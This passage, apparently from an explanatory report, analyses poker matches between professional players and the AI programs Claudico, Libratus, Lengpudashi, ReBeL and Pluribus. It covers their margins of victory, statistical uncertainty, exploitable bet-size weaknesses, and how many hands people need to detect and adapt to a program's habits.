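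Results varied less from hand to hand in the Claudico match than in DeepStack's, partly because of the duplicate cards. The Claudico match's standard error implies a standard deviation of 13 to 16 big blinds per hand, compared with 24 for DeepStack's. The estimate of 262,000 hands, which was based on DeepStack's match, was therefore too high. Between 80,000 and 114,000 hands would have been enough to reduce the 95% margin of error to the size of the humans' lead.

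### Bets that Claudico misread

Claudico's developers, like PsOpti1's, worked with a smaller game that treated similar hands alike. It also had only a short list of bet sizes. A supercomputer spent several months approximating its equilibrium.

A human could bet any amount, including amounts that weren't on the list. Claudico then pretended that the bet was one of the two nearest listed sizes, choosing between them at random. For a bet x between listed sizes A and B, all measured as fractions of the pot, the probability of treating it as A was

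(B − x)(1 + A) ÷ ((B − A)(1 + x))

Suppose a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest options are checking (A = 0) and betting a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). The bet is 0.2 of the pot (x = 0.2), so Claudico treats it as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet otherwise.

When Claudico misread a bet, its count of the chips in the pot was also wrong, and the error could grow as the hand went on. Ganzfried describes two costly examples.

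In one hand, Claudico had an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop. It had treated a raise as smaller than it was, so it played as though it had put in about 7,000, and folded. Calling was justified if Claudico would win at least about 25% of the time, and it would have won about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines.

In the other, a human made a raise slightly smaller than the smallest one on Claudico's list. There was only about a 3% chance that Claudico would treat this as a call, but it did. Later, after putting in three-quarters of its chips, it folded a good hand to an all-in bet, although it was ahead. Calling would have taken about 5,000 more chips for a final pot of 40,000, so it needed to win only one time in eight to break even.

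After the match, Ganzfried and Polk went through the logs of both hands and agreed that Claudico's decisions would have been reasonable if the pots had been the size it assumed. Polk seemed to regard these misreadings of the pot size as its biggest weakness. An opponent who knows about this weakness can exploit it by choosing awkward bet sizes. Ganzfried doesn't say when the players first noticed it or how much they won from it.

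### Hands that Claudico treated alike

Claudico also made errors because it treated similar hands as identical. It might play a pair of jacks exactly like a pair of queens, for example, and such errors grew as a hand progressed, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *LIFE is NOT Chess*.

For the last round of betting, Claudico calculated a new, more detailed strategy during the hand. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play. But Claudico still grouped hands by their chance of winning, which caused trouble when it made very large bluffs.

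Suppose the five public cards include three spades, so anyone with two more spades has a flush. Claudico has a three and a two, which is worthless. If the three is a spade, the opponent can't have it and is slightly less likely to have a flush, so the hand is better for bluffing than the same hand without a spade. Claudico put both hands in its weakest group and treated them alike. It once bluffed without a spade, betting about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700.

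The players noticed and exploited some "all-too-obvious bluffs" by Claudico during the match, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante*. The developers also became concerned and, partway through the match, removed the largest bets from Claudico's strategy for the last betting round. But Kim later told Ganzfried that the players' analysis showed Claudico's large bets had been profitable.

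Claudico, whose name is Latin for "I limp", also often "limped", meaning that as the dealer it started the hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. Poker books condemn this as a beginner's habit, but Claudico limped with almost 10% of its hands, and the players' analysis suggested that these hands were profitable overall. A play that looked wrong to specialists was not necessarily a weakness they could exploit.

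### Changes during the Claudico match

Before the match, the specialists had been able to observe the play of Tartanian7, an earlier version of Claudico. During the match, Polk took notes whenever Claudico did something unexpected.

Claudico changed too. The researchers removed its largest bets and used a supercomputer to refine its strategy throughout the match. Halfway through, Sandholm said that both sides were already playing better than at the start.

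Polk was 400,368 chips ahead after the first week but finished with a lead of 213,671. Crowe attributes the smaller lead to a change in Claudico's strategy, though luck may also have contributed. Even if Claudico did improve, Polk's result doesn't measure how much he learned.

### Libratus's winning margin

Sandholm and his students then scrapped Claudico and started again, according to Communications of the ACM. Their new program, Libratus, played from 11 to 30 January 2017. Kim and Les returned, and Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay joined them. The organisers again used duplicate cards.

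*In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros* lists how many chips each player lost:

| Player | Chips lost to Libratus | Loss (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | 29 |
| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | 93 |
| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | 174 |
| Jason Les | 880,087 | 293 |
| Team | 1,766,250 | 147 |

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two sides were equally good and the hands were independent. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard error as 39 mbb/g. The 95% interval is therefore about 71 to 223 mbb/g, and even the low end is more than a professional usually hopes to win.

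The differences between the four players are less certain. Brown and colleagues estimate a standard error of 78 mbb/g for Kim's result. If all four had been equally good, luck would have given their results a standard deviation of about that size. The actual figure is 114, which four equally good players could easily produce by chance. By contrast, the differences among the players who finished their matches against DeepStack were far too large to be luck.

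The four players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the player in last place. Kim's share was about $75,000. The total didn't depend on whether they beat Libratus, and an idea that helped all four equally would not have earned any of them more money, but they still shared their ideas with each other.

### Studying at night

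Carnegie Mellon gave the players records of each day's hands, which they studied together every night, according to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). Chou said they shared notes and looked for weaknesses they could all exploit (Spice and Allen, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, 2017).

Working together gave the players four times as much data as each would have had alone. The team played about 6,000 hands a day, or 1,500 each. In a situation that came up once in ten hands, a player using only his own 150 examples from a day could estimate a folding rate near 50% for Libratus to within about eight percentage points. With the team's 600 examples, he could estimate it to within about four.

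But they had to wait until the evening for this information. Online professionals normally play with a display that shows statistics about their opponent, and the players in Pittsburgh didn't have one. McAulay told Engadget that when they suspected Libratus was folding less often, they would keep playing and check the records that night. He said the delay cost them a lot of money.

The players had one advantage over Libratus. According to Sandholm and Brown, they could use the time it took to act as a clue to its cards, but the researchers had agreed that Libratus would not use the players' timing.

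The team lost ground at first but recovered to within $50,000 of Libratus on the sixth day. That night they decided to try reraising before the flop with every hand. Les said they had reason to believe one particular reraise size would work well against the program. Kim called the plan a "crazy strategy" that they would never use online.

The plan failed, although Les and Kim said they were also unlucky. By the end of the ninth day, Libratus was 459,154 chips ahead after 49,240 hands, and the humans never took the lead as a team. They kept betting aggressively early in each hand. Carnegie Mellon University says they did this because they wanted to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest.

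Tiredness and frustration probably affected the last days of the match. Shortly before the end, Kim told Engadget that he had been upset the day before and made many big mistakes. By then the team had little chance of catching up and planned to play the remaining hands quickly. The final margin may therefore overstate Libratus's advantage over rested specialists who still thought they could win.

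### Unfamiliar bet sizes

According to Sandholm and Brown, humans usually bet between half the pot and the full pot, while Libratus bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times it. They say humans can manage only one or two bet sizes in a given situation, but Libratus could balance about ten. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, Kim put the number at 10 or 15 and said balancing that many would be far too complicated for a person to do correctly.

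The one-bet game from earlier shows why unusual sizes are difficult to face. The bettor should bluff with bet ÷ (pot + bet) of the worthless hands, and the caller should call pot ÷ (pot + bet) of the time. The right frequencies change greatly with the size of the bet:

| Bet size | Worthless hands to bluff with | Bets to call |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the pot | 9% | 91% |
| Half the pot | 33% | 67% |
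| The pot | 50% | 50% |
| 20 times the pot | 95% | 5% |

A specialist has years of practice with bets in the middle of this range but very little with bets at either end. In full HUNL, a player facing a bet also has to decide which hands to call with, and choosing badly can lose money even against an equilibrium strategy.

Libratus also changed its bet sizes between hands. When it first calculated a new strategy during a hand, it raised or lowered all its planned bets by a random percentage of up to 8%. A bet of 1,000 chips in one hand might be 930 or 1,060 in a similar one. Brown and Sandholm say this forced opponents to keep adapting.

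The correct response changed only slightly. For a bet near the size of the pot, making the bet 8% larger or smaller changes the correct calling frequency in the one-bet game from 50% to 48% or 52%. But the players could not memorise an answer to each exact bet size.

### How Libratus filled gaps overnight

Libratus avoided many of Claudico's errors. In the last two betting rounds, it treated each hand separately instead of grouping similar ones. When an opponent made an unexpected bet in those rounds, Libratus calculated a response to the actual amount.

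Brown and Sandholm tested how much this mattered in a small poker variant with three bet sizes, using a program whose strategy covered only two of them. The program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/g when it rounded the third size to one of those two, and 119 mbb/g when it calculated a new response instead. A person would win less than these worst-case figures, but the difference shows why bet sizes were a sensible place to look for weaknesses.

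Another weakness of Claudico's last-round calculations was that they assumed the opponent had followed Claudico's own precomputed strategy up to that point. An opponent who had played differently could reach the last round with different hands from those the calculations allowed for. Libratus mostly used a safer method. For each hand the opponent might hold, it estimated how much that hand would earn against its original strategy, then looked for a new strategy that wouldn't let the opponent earn more. Because these were estimates, the protection was only approximate.

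In the first two rounds, Libratus normally used a strategy that it had calculated before the match. It had a long list of bet sizes but still rounded any bet that was not on the list. To reduce the resulting errors, its developers gave it a "self-improver", which worked as follows:

1. During the day, Libratus recorded the sizes of the bets that all four players made in the first betting round.
2. After play, it looked for sizes that the players had used often and that were far from anything on its list. A common bet close to a listed size mattered less, because rounding it caused only a small error.
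3. It chose three sizes, which was about as many as the supercomputer could handle in 24 hours.
4. The supercomputer approximated an equilibrium strategy for the play that followed each of those bets.
5. If a calculation was accurate enough by morning, Libratus added the bet size and the new strategy to what it already had.

A player who made the same bet the next day could face a response calculated for that exact size. Larger weaknesses sometimes took more than one night to fix, according to *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017).

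The players' plan to reraise with every hand may have helped this process. The plan relied on a particular bet size in the first betting round. If Libratus's strategy didn't already include that size, repeating it all day would have moved it up the list of gaps to fill. Brown and Sandholm don't say whether Libratus added it.

Brown and Sandholm say that Libratus mostly used the players' bet sizes to decide what to calculate, and did not look for mistakes in how they played. The new strategies it calculated were meant to work against any opponent. Press accounts tended to make the system sound more adaptable than this. Communications of the ACM, for example, reported that Libratus constantly evaluated its strategies and changed those that weren't productive.

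Some of the new strategies were a partial exception. Libratus calculated them on the riskier assumption that opponents would always use the added bet size in that situation, so it used them only against players who did so most of the time.

### What the players could learn from a changing opponent

Chou said that every time the team found a weakness, it disappeared the next day. Kim told Aupperlee that either Libratus had fixed the weakness or the players had been wrong about it.

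When a plan against Libratus failed, there were two plausible explanations. With only a day's data, the players would sometimes have mistaken random variation for a weakness, and a plan based on that mistake would have failed even if Libratus had stayed the same. Libratus was also changing overnight, but only in selected parts of the game. The players couldn't tell which explanation applied to a particular failure.

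Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that both the humans and the program, Libratus, adapted during the match, so the result can't show how much the humans learned. They might have learned little, or they might have learned a great deal while Libratus improved even more. In the second case, an unchanged Libratus would have won by less.

A better test of human learning would have used two copies of Libratus, one that improved each night and one that stayed the same. If the players didn't know which copy they were facing, any improvement against the unchanged one would have come mainly from their learning. The difference between their results against the two copies would have measured the value of the overnight changes.

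### The same players against different programs

Kim and Les played both Claudico and Libratus, so their results against the two programs can be compared. Together they lost 9,991 chips to Claudico over 40,000 hands, or about 2 mbb/g, which is practically even. They lost 965,736 to Libratus over 60,000 hands, or 161 mbb/g.

This comparison suggests that Libratus was the stronger program, and it isn't affected by the two teams having different members. But the difference of about 158 mbb/g has a 95% interval of at least ±170, so luck could explain it. Kim and Les also had more experience by 2017, and the second match was longer.

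Kim later played a third program, ReBeL, developed at Facebook AI Research. ReBeL learned by playing against itself and, like DeepStack, calculates a new strategy during each hand. Kim played 7,500 hands against it and lost 165 mbb/g, after Brown and colleagues used AIVAT to adjust for luck.

These are Kim's results against the three programs. The interval for Claudico assumes that his results varied as much as they did against Libratus:

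| Program | Hands | Kim's win rate (mbb/g) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico (2015) | 20,000 | +35 | ±190 |
| Libratus (2017) | 30,000 | −29 | ±150 |
| ReBeL (2020) | 7,500 | −165 | ±135 |

The first two intervals are probably too narrow, because duplicate play reduces luck only when two partners' results are combined. The standard error estimated for Kim's result against Libratus is exactly twice the team's, which accounts for his playing a quarter of the hands but not for the extra luck in one player's result.

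Kim's results get steadily worse, as they would if each program were stronger than the last, but none of the differences between his results is statistically significant. Even the largest, between Claudico and ReBeL, is 200 mbb/g with an interval of about ±230. Of his individual results, only the loss to ReBeL is significant.

Brown and colleagues describe Kim as the player who did best against Libratus, which makes him a natural choice of opponent for ReBeL. But the best of four results usually includes some good luck. If all four specialists were equally good, Kim's true loss rate to Libratus was around 147 mbb/g, and his loss of 165 mbb/g to ReBeL was only slightly worse.

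Kim also had only a quarter as many hands to learn how ReBeL played. With more time he might have done better, or lost just as much because ReBeL had few weaknesses to find. Brown and colleagues say that ReBeL achieved "superhuman performance" in HUNL, but their only direct evidence from human opponents is this match against one specialist.

### Lengpudashi and a less specialised team

In April 2017, a little over two months after the Libratus match ended, a version of the program called Lengpudashi, or "cold poker master", played six people on the Chinese island of Hainan. Alan Du, a venture capitalist and amateur player who had won a World Series of Poker event in 2016, led the human side, Team Dragons. His teammates included a former Oracle engineer and startup entrepreneurs, who tried to use their knowledge of machine learning against the program, according to AI Business' *Poker Playing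 AI Beats Chinese World Series of Poker Veteran*.

The match consisted of 36,000 hands over five days. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Takes on Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017) reports that each person played ten hours a day, two hands at a time. The winning side would take the whole prize of about $290,000. Sandholm said beforehand that the match was an exhibition and "not a scientific experiment", because the number of hands was relatively small.

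*Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017) reports that Lengpudashi won by 792,327 chips, or 220 mbb/g. All six players lost, according to *China's star poker players fold against smart machine* (Caixin Global, 2017).

The margin was 73 mbb/g larger than Libratus's against the specialists. Weaker opponents with less time to learn might well lose by more, but luck could also explain the difference. If results varied as much as in the Libratus match, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±160 mbb/g.

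The gap between the two matches is wider when they are compared after a similar number of hands. After 49,240 hands, the specialists were losing to Libratus by 93 mbb/g, less than half of what Team Dragons lost over 36,000 hands. But the difference of 127 mbb/g has an interval of about ±180, so it could be due to chance.

Even a clear difference would have had more than one possible cause. Team Dragons had less HUNL experience than the specialists and 15 fewer days to study the program, which may also have improved since January. Separating the effects of skill and time would require at least one more match against the same version of the program, with either specialists given only five days or a team like Team Dragons given 20.

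## Could elite players adapt to Pluribus at a six-player table?

Libratus's overnight changes made it hard to tell how much its opponents had learned. Pluribus played a fixed strategy, so if its opponents did better over time, the cause would have to be their own learning, a change in who was playing, or luck. But Pluribus played at tables of six, where game theory gives a program much weaker guarantees against losing in the long run and each opponent sees much less of how it plays.

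### Why an equilibrium strategy can lose

The guarantee that an exact equilibrium strategy won't lose on average no longer holds with three or more players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a coin. Everyone choosing heads is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose two coins, and so is everyone choosing tails. If one player follows the heads equilibrium while the other two follow the tails equilibrium, the first player loses two coins every round, even though the others haven't colluded. Everyone choosing at random is also an equilibrium, but a player who does this against two who always choose tails loses an average of one coin per round.

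Brown and Sandholm add that even approximating an equilibrium is hard with more than two players. They therefore aimed instead for a program that consistently beat people, including elite professionals. Facebook AI (2019), where Brown worked, says this is what researchers commonly mean by "superhuman".

In an interview on Imbue's podcast (*Noam Brown, FAIR*, 2023), Brown said people are very good at finding weaknesses, so the poker work aimed for a strategy that opponents couldn't beat even if they knew it. Theory supports that aim for two players, but for six the evidence has to come mainly from matches, which makes the human opponents more important than they were in heads-up poker.

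In a note to their paper, Brown and Sandholm say that top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 learned to beat programs that had first beaten them. They suggest this may have happened because the programs' training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus's methods have no such guarantee at a six-player table either.

### How Pluribus allows for opponents who change

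Pluribus calculated a basic strategy, which its developers call the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself for eight days. It mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and calculates a more detailed strategy in the later ones. If three or more players see the flop, its calculation in that round doesn't extend to the end of the hand.

Beyond that point, the calculation lets each remaining player continue with either the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which fold more, call more or raise more. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) create the folding version by multiplying each probability of folding by five, then rescaling all the probabilities so they add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the folding version folds 56% of the time. A plan that works only against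 opponents who stick to the blueprint scores badly in this calculation.

Awkward bet sizes, which caused Claudico so much trouble, are also less useful against Pluribus. After the first betting round, Pluribus adds an opponent's exact bet to its calculation. In the first round, it still rounds bets if they are close to a size in the blueprint or if more than four players remain in the hand.

### Five professionals and one program

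Thirteen professionals played in the main match, each of whom had won more than $1 million playing poker. They included all four specialists who had lost to Libratus. Another was Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at six-player cash games, according to Facebook AI.

The elite players played 10,000 hands over 12 days, with five of them and one copy of Pluribus at the table. Everyone began each hand with 100 big blinds. The organisers chose each day's players from those available and gave each person an alias for the whole experiment. The players could therefore track one another's habits without knowing who anyone was, though they knew which player was Pluribus.

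A day's play usually lasted about four hours, and most players played at least four tables at once. Brown and Sandholm told the players not to use software to help with strategy during play. They also asked the players not to mention the experiment to anyone until it was over. That ruled out the nightly meetings where Libratus's opponents had pooled their ideas.

The players shared $50,000. Someone with a luck-adjusted win rate of X mbb/g earned

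1 + 0.005X dollars per hand

with X limited to between −120 and 120, so pay ranged from $0.40 to $1.60. At the usual pace of 180 hands an hour, an average player made about $180 an hour. Unlike the prizes in the DeepStack study, this gave everyone within those limits a reason to care about each decision.

Pluribus won 48 mbb/g after adjustment with AIVAT, with a standard error of 25. A one-tailed test, which checks only for a win, gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-tailed test, which also checks for a loss, would give about 0.056, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 97 mbb/g. The one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers wanted to know whether Pluribus was better, but the result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

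The players also completed 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm excluded these hands, although including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate to 50.9 mbb/g. Facebook AI reports a p-value of 0.021 for the match, which is the value the higher win rate would produce.

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus had lower win rates than Libratus or DeepStack. This doesn't make it a weaker program, because win rates tend to be lower at a six-player table than in heads-up play, as people fold most hands before much money goes into the pot.

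The match is weak evidence about any particular player. The player who took part in the most hands won 142 mbb/g after a luck adjustment simpler than AIVAT, but the standard error was 86, and some of those winnings came from other humans. With the same adjustment, the humans as a group finished about 73 mbb/g ahead of Pluribus, close to their unadjusted lead in chips. The case that Pluribus was better therefore depends on AIVAT, which could also correct for luck in Pluribus's own decisions.

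### How much of Pluribus each player saw

Five people played each of the 10,000 hands, so the 13 professionals averaged about 3,850 hands each, or 21 hours at the usual pace, but the median was 2,560. One person played 9,121 hands and another played 488, and the six busiest players played almost four-fifths of the total.

The average professional played slightly more hands against Pluribus than DeepStack's opponents who finished played against DeepStack, but the hands were less informative. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, analysed the hands Brown and Sandholm released. In their data, Pluribus folded about 74% of the time before the flop, and the humans about 73%. An average professional therefore saw Pluribus stay in for roughly 1,000 hands. If the two decisions were unrelated, the professional would also have stayed in for about 270 of those. The true number is probably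 lower, because players fold more often after somebody raises.

By comparison, each of Libratus's opponents played 30,000 hands in which the program was the only other player.

Each player also had four other people to study. Pluribus won 48 mbb/g from five opponents, so each lost an average of about 10 mbb/g to it. A player who learned to break even against Pluribus, with everything else unchanged, would have earned about five cents more per hand. They could easily have gained more by finding a weakness in one of the other professionals.

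One of Loeliger's decisions shows how hard it was to learn about Pluribus in particular. *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which Pluribus held an ace and a two and kept betting without making a pair. On the river, it bet its last 6,550 chips into a pot of 7,200, and Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

Calling would have been profitable if Pluribus was bluffing at least 32% of the time (the 6,550 call divided by the 20,300 pot after it). Loeliger's fold lost him this pot but may still have been correct, depending on how often Pluribus bluffed in such situations. Estimating a frequency near 32% to within ten percentage points takes more than 80 examples, and he could see Pluribus's cards only when somebody called.

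### One professional and five copies

A separate experiment gave players more chances to observe Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the 2000 World Series of Poker Main Event, and Darren Elias, who held four World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The copies didn't know who their opponent was and couldn't work together. If each copy stayed in as often as Pluribus did in the main match, each man saw the program play about 6,500 hands, compared with 1,000 for an average player in the main match.

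Ferguson and Elias played at home on their own schedules and could take as long as they liked. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better would get another $2,000. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Ferguson won the bonus.

To reduce the effect of luck further, the researchers replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. This doesn't favour either side, because a copy of Pluribus playing against five other copies breaks even on average.

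Loeliger took the same test, but finished after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper. Facebook AI published his result separately:

| Player | Loss to Pluribus (mbb/g) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 40 | 22 | −3 to 83 |
| Chris Ferguson | 25 | 20 | −14 to 65 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5 | 10 | −15 to 25 |

Elias and Ferguson lost an average of 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.014. Elias's loss was significant by the same test (p = 0.033), but Ferguson's was not (p = 0.107). With Loeliger included, the average loss falls to 23 mbb/g, with a 95% interval of about ±21.

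Brown and Sandholm say that Ferguson's smaller loss may reflect luck, skill, or a cautious strategy of tending to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations. The difference between him and Elias was only 15 mbb/g, with an interval of about ±58, so luck alone could explain it. Folding would limit the losses from facing an unfamiliar style, but it's a poor way to learn about that style because a player who folds to a bet doesn't see the opponent's cards.

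Loeliger's result is the best evidence about a specialist in this form of poker, and it doesn't show that Pluribus was better than him. He had also played Pluribus in the main match, so his result could reflect that experience as well as skill. But the difference between his result and Elias's is small enough to be luck.

### Did anyone find a weakness?

Brown and Sandholm published a graph of Pluribus's results over the 12 days of the main match. They say its relatively steady performance suggests that the humans could not find exploitable weaknesses. In *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*, Brown told Dengler that Pluribus beats elite professionals even when they have "time to observe the bot's strategy and adapt to it". Facebook AI went further and said the experts had "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt".

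"Ample" is hard to justify when half of the players played 2,560 hands or fewer. The graph is also weak evidence, partly because results this noisy could hide a substantial decline and partly because the players changed from day to day. Someone who first played near the end of the match had no more experience of Pluribus than the people who played on the first day. If stronger players played early and weaker ones late, the line could stay level while every individual was improving. A better graph would have sorted the hands by how many each player had already played against Pluribus.

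The players' comments mostly support the researchers. Les, who had faced Claudico and Libratus, told Hernandez that playing Pluribus felt "very hopeless". Michael Gagliano said the program waited for people to slip up, while its human opponents had to cope with tiredness and stress. He also told Carnegie Mellon University that Pluribus made several plays that humans don't make, especially in its bet sizes. People should be able to learn from these unfamiliar plays, but the plays could be either mistakes to exploit or good moves that professionals had overlooked.

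At least one professional, Elias, found weaknesses in an earlier version. In *Pluribus*, an online discussion thread, the pseudonymous writer gwern quotes a press account in which Elias says "you could find holes in the way it played". One was that it bluffed too often. The researchers took suggestions from Elias and other players, then modified and retrained the program. Elias said of the later version that "you couldn't find any holes".

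This suggests that professionals could recognise a large weakness, so their failure to find one in the final version is stronger evidence that it had none. It also means that players had adapted to Pluribus to some extent before the official tests, and that the program benefited. Its strategy came entirely from self-play, as Brown and Sandholm say, but people helped to identify what needed fixing.

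In online answers that gwern also quotes, Brown said the professionals apparently found no weaknesses and didn't think they would have found any with more time. A commenter in the same thread disagreed, saying that a participant they had talked to thought Pluribus "definitely had holes". The comment is second-hand and doesn't describe the holes. Even if they existed, the player may not have known how to profit from them.

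### What other researchers did with the hands

The released hands are unusually useful because they include every player's private cards. For example, *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) used them to compare file formats, and Haaf and colleagues used them to study how players behave after winning or losing.

Researchers looked at whether a player folded before the flop, and used a statistical model to estimate how much the player avoided risk and how consistently the player chose the better option. After a win or a loss, the humans appeared to take more risks and become less rational, while Pluribus appeared to become more cautious and more rational.

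The result for Pluribus casts doubt on the method, because a fixed strategy can't react to the previous hand. The hands that follow a win or loss may differ in some way not included in the model, such as where the players were sitting. This could also explain some of the apparent change in the humans.

Haaf and colleagues also combined all 13 professionals into a single average player, so their analysis can't show whether any individual learned to play better against Pluribus. Tracing one person's results across the 67 sessions in the data would be a more direct test. Anyone who tries it will first have to check the aliases, because some appear to be mislabelled.

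## How much time do people need to adapt to an unfamiliar player?

The people who played DeepStack, Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus had very different chances to learn:

| Match | Hands per person | Calendar time | Shared study | Changes to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Median 852; 3,000 for the 11 finishers | Four weeks | None reported | None |
| Claudico | 20,000 | Two weeks | In the evenings | Developers removed some bets and kept refining its strategy |
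| Libratus | 30,000 | 20 days | Every night, with records of the day's hands | New responses added overnight |
| Pluribus, one copy against five people | Median 2,560 | 12 days | Organisers asked players not to discuss the match | None |
| Pluribus, five copies against one person | 5,000 | The player's own schedule | None reported | None |

No player faced an unchanging program over a long match. Claudico and Libratus changed while the specialists were studying them. DeepStack and Pluribus did not change, but nobody played as many as 10,000 hands against either.

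### How long it takes to notice a habit

Some flaws show up in a single hand. A specialist who sees a program put three-quarters of its chips into the pot and then fold, as Claudico did, has good reason to suspect a mistake. It takes much longer to notice that a program bluffs too often, because good players bluff too.

Suppose the bettor in the one-bet game bets the size of the pot. A balanced bettor is bluffing with a third of these bets, while one who bluffs with every worthless hand is bluffing with half of them. To tell the two apart, the caller needs to see the bettor's cards this many times:

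n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the balanced share of bluffs, 1/3, and p₁ is the excessive share, 1/2. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the caller an 80% chance of detecting a bettor who bluffs half the time. The answer is about 65 revealed hands.

In HUNL, a player has to wait for the right situation and usually has to call to see the program's cards. Suppose, for illustration, that the situation comes up once in 200 hands and the player calls half the time. Seeing the program's cards 65 times would then take 65 × 2 × 200 = 26,000 hands. A common situation before the flop would take far fewer hands, and a rare bluff on the river could take many more.

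Under the same assumptions, each of Libratus's opponents would see 75 examples over the match, and each of Claudico's would see 50. A player who finished the DeepStack match would see seven or eight, which is enough to notice only an extreme habit. Even a balanced bettor would show eight good hands in a row about 4% of the time.

Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the program bluffed with 40% of its bets instead of a third, the caller would need about 400 revealed hands to detect the difference. That would take about 160,000 hands of play, more than the 120,000 in the whole Libratus match.

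A player who notices a weakness late also has little time to profit from it. Suppose the pot is 20 big blinds, the program bets another 20, and half of these bets are bluffs. Calling wins an average of 10 big blinds. A player who had been calling half the time would win an average of 5 more by always calling, which is worth 25 mbb/g if the situation comes up once in 200 hands. But if the player takes 26,000 hands of a 30,000-hand match to notice, only 4,000 remain, and the gain averaged over the whole match is about 3 mbb/g.

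### Learning faster

Four players who pool their notes need only 6,500 hands each to collect the same 65 examples. At the pace of the Libratus match, that takes a little over four days. Each player then has 23,500 hands left, and the discovery is worth about 20 mbb/g over the match.

Deliberate testing can speed this up further. In the one-bet game, calling and folding earn the same against a balanced bettor, so a suspicious caller can call every time at no expected cost. This reveals every hand and halves the time again, to about two days for a team of four. In real poker, some of these calls would lose money because the player's own hand might be too weak to beat some of the bluffs. But a fixed program doesn't adjust to exploit predictable testing, which let Gautam Rao probe PsOpti1.

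Prior knowledge also helps. Suppose a player at first thinks it equally likely that the program bluffs with a third of its bets or with half. Each bluff the player sees multiplies the odds in favor of half by 1.5 (½ ÷ ⅓), and each good hand multiplies them by 0.75 (½ ÷ ⅔). If the program bluffs with half its bets, the odds take about 50 revealed hands on average to reach 19 to 1. A player who starts at 4 to 1 in favor of half needs about 26.

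A player who has faced an earlier version of a program may have seen it bluff too often, as Darren Elias did with Pluribus. But the researchers then retrained Pluribus, so what he had learned could have misled him in the official test.

A team that checks many situations for weaknesses will get more false alarms. If the specialists check 100 situations in a perfectly balanced program, with a 5% error rate for each, they should expect to find five weaknesses that don't exist. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, they would need about 150 revealed hands for each situation. If each situation comes up once in 200 hands and half the hands are revealed, that takes about 61,000 hands, or ten days of play for the four specialists in the Libratus match. Their nightly plans were often based on much less evidence, which may be one reason so many failed the next day.

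### Did the results stay steady?

Pluribus's developers took its fairly steady results as a sign that the humans had found no weaknesses. A simple check is to compare the program's win rates in the first and second halves of the match.

Each half has half as many hands, so its win rate has twice the variance of the overall result. Subtracting one half from the other adds their variances, for a total of four times the original. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the whole match:

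| Match | Margin (mbb/g) | Standard error, whole match | Standard error, difference between halves | Change needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 11 finishers | 394 | 21 | 42 | 83 |
| Claudico | 92 | 47 to 56 | 94 to 112 | 184 to 220 |
| Libratus | 147 | 40 | 80 | 157 |
| Pluribus, five people | 48 | 25 | 50 | 98 |

For Pluribus, a change would have to be about 100 mbb/g, twice the margin of the entire match, to be distinguishable from chance. It would have to be about 140 mbb/g for an 80% chance of detecting it.

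Testing for a gradual decline is only slightly more efficient than comparing halves. If Pluribus had gone steadily from winning 133 mbb/g at the start to losing 37 by the end, its average would still have been 48, and the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting the decline. The results are therefore compatible with no learning, but also with the humans having learned enough to beat Pluribus.

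The p-value of 0.0002 for Libratus's victory implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g, so a change between halves would have to exceed the program's whole winning margin to be statistically significant. According to the published totals, Libratus won 93 mbb/g over the first 49,240 hands and 185 over the remaining 70,760. The humans did worse as the match went on, but the difference of 92 has a 95% interval of about ±160. The difference could be due to luck, the overnight changes, or the specialists' tiredness.

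Brown and Sandholm plot Libratus's results as a running average, which makes late changes hard to see. If Libratus had done 120 mbb/g worse in the last tenth of the match, the line would have ended only 12 mbb/g lower.

DeepStack has the best data for detecting learning, because its luck adjustment was very effective and its winning margin was large. If the players who finished their matches had reduced their losses by a quarter from the first half to the second, the change would probably have been statistically significant. But they played only 3,000 hands each, so a lack of improvement would show little about what they could have done over 30,000.

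### Why learning complicates the margin of error

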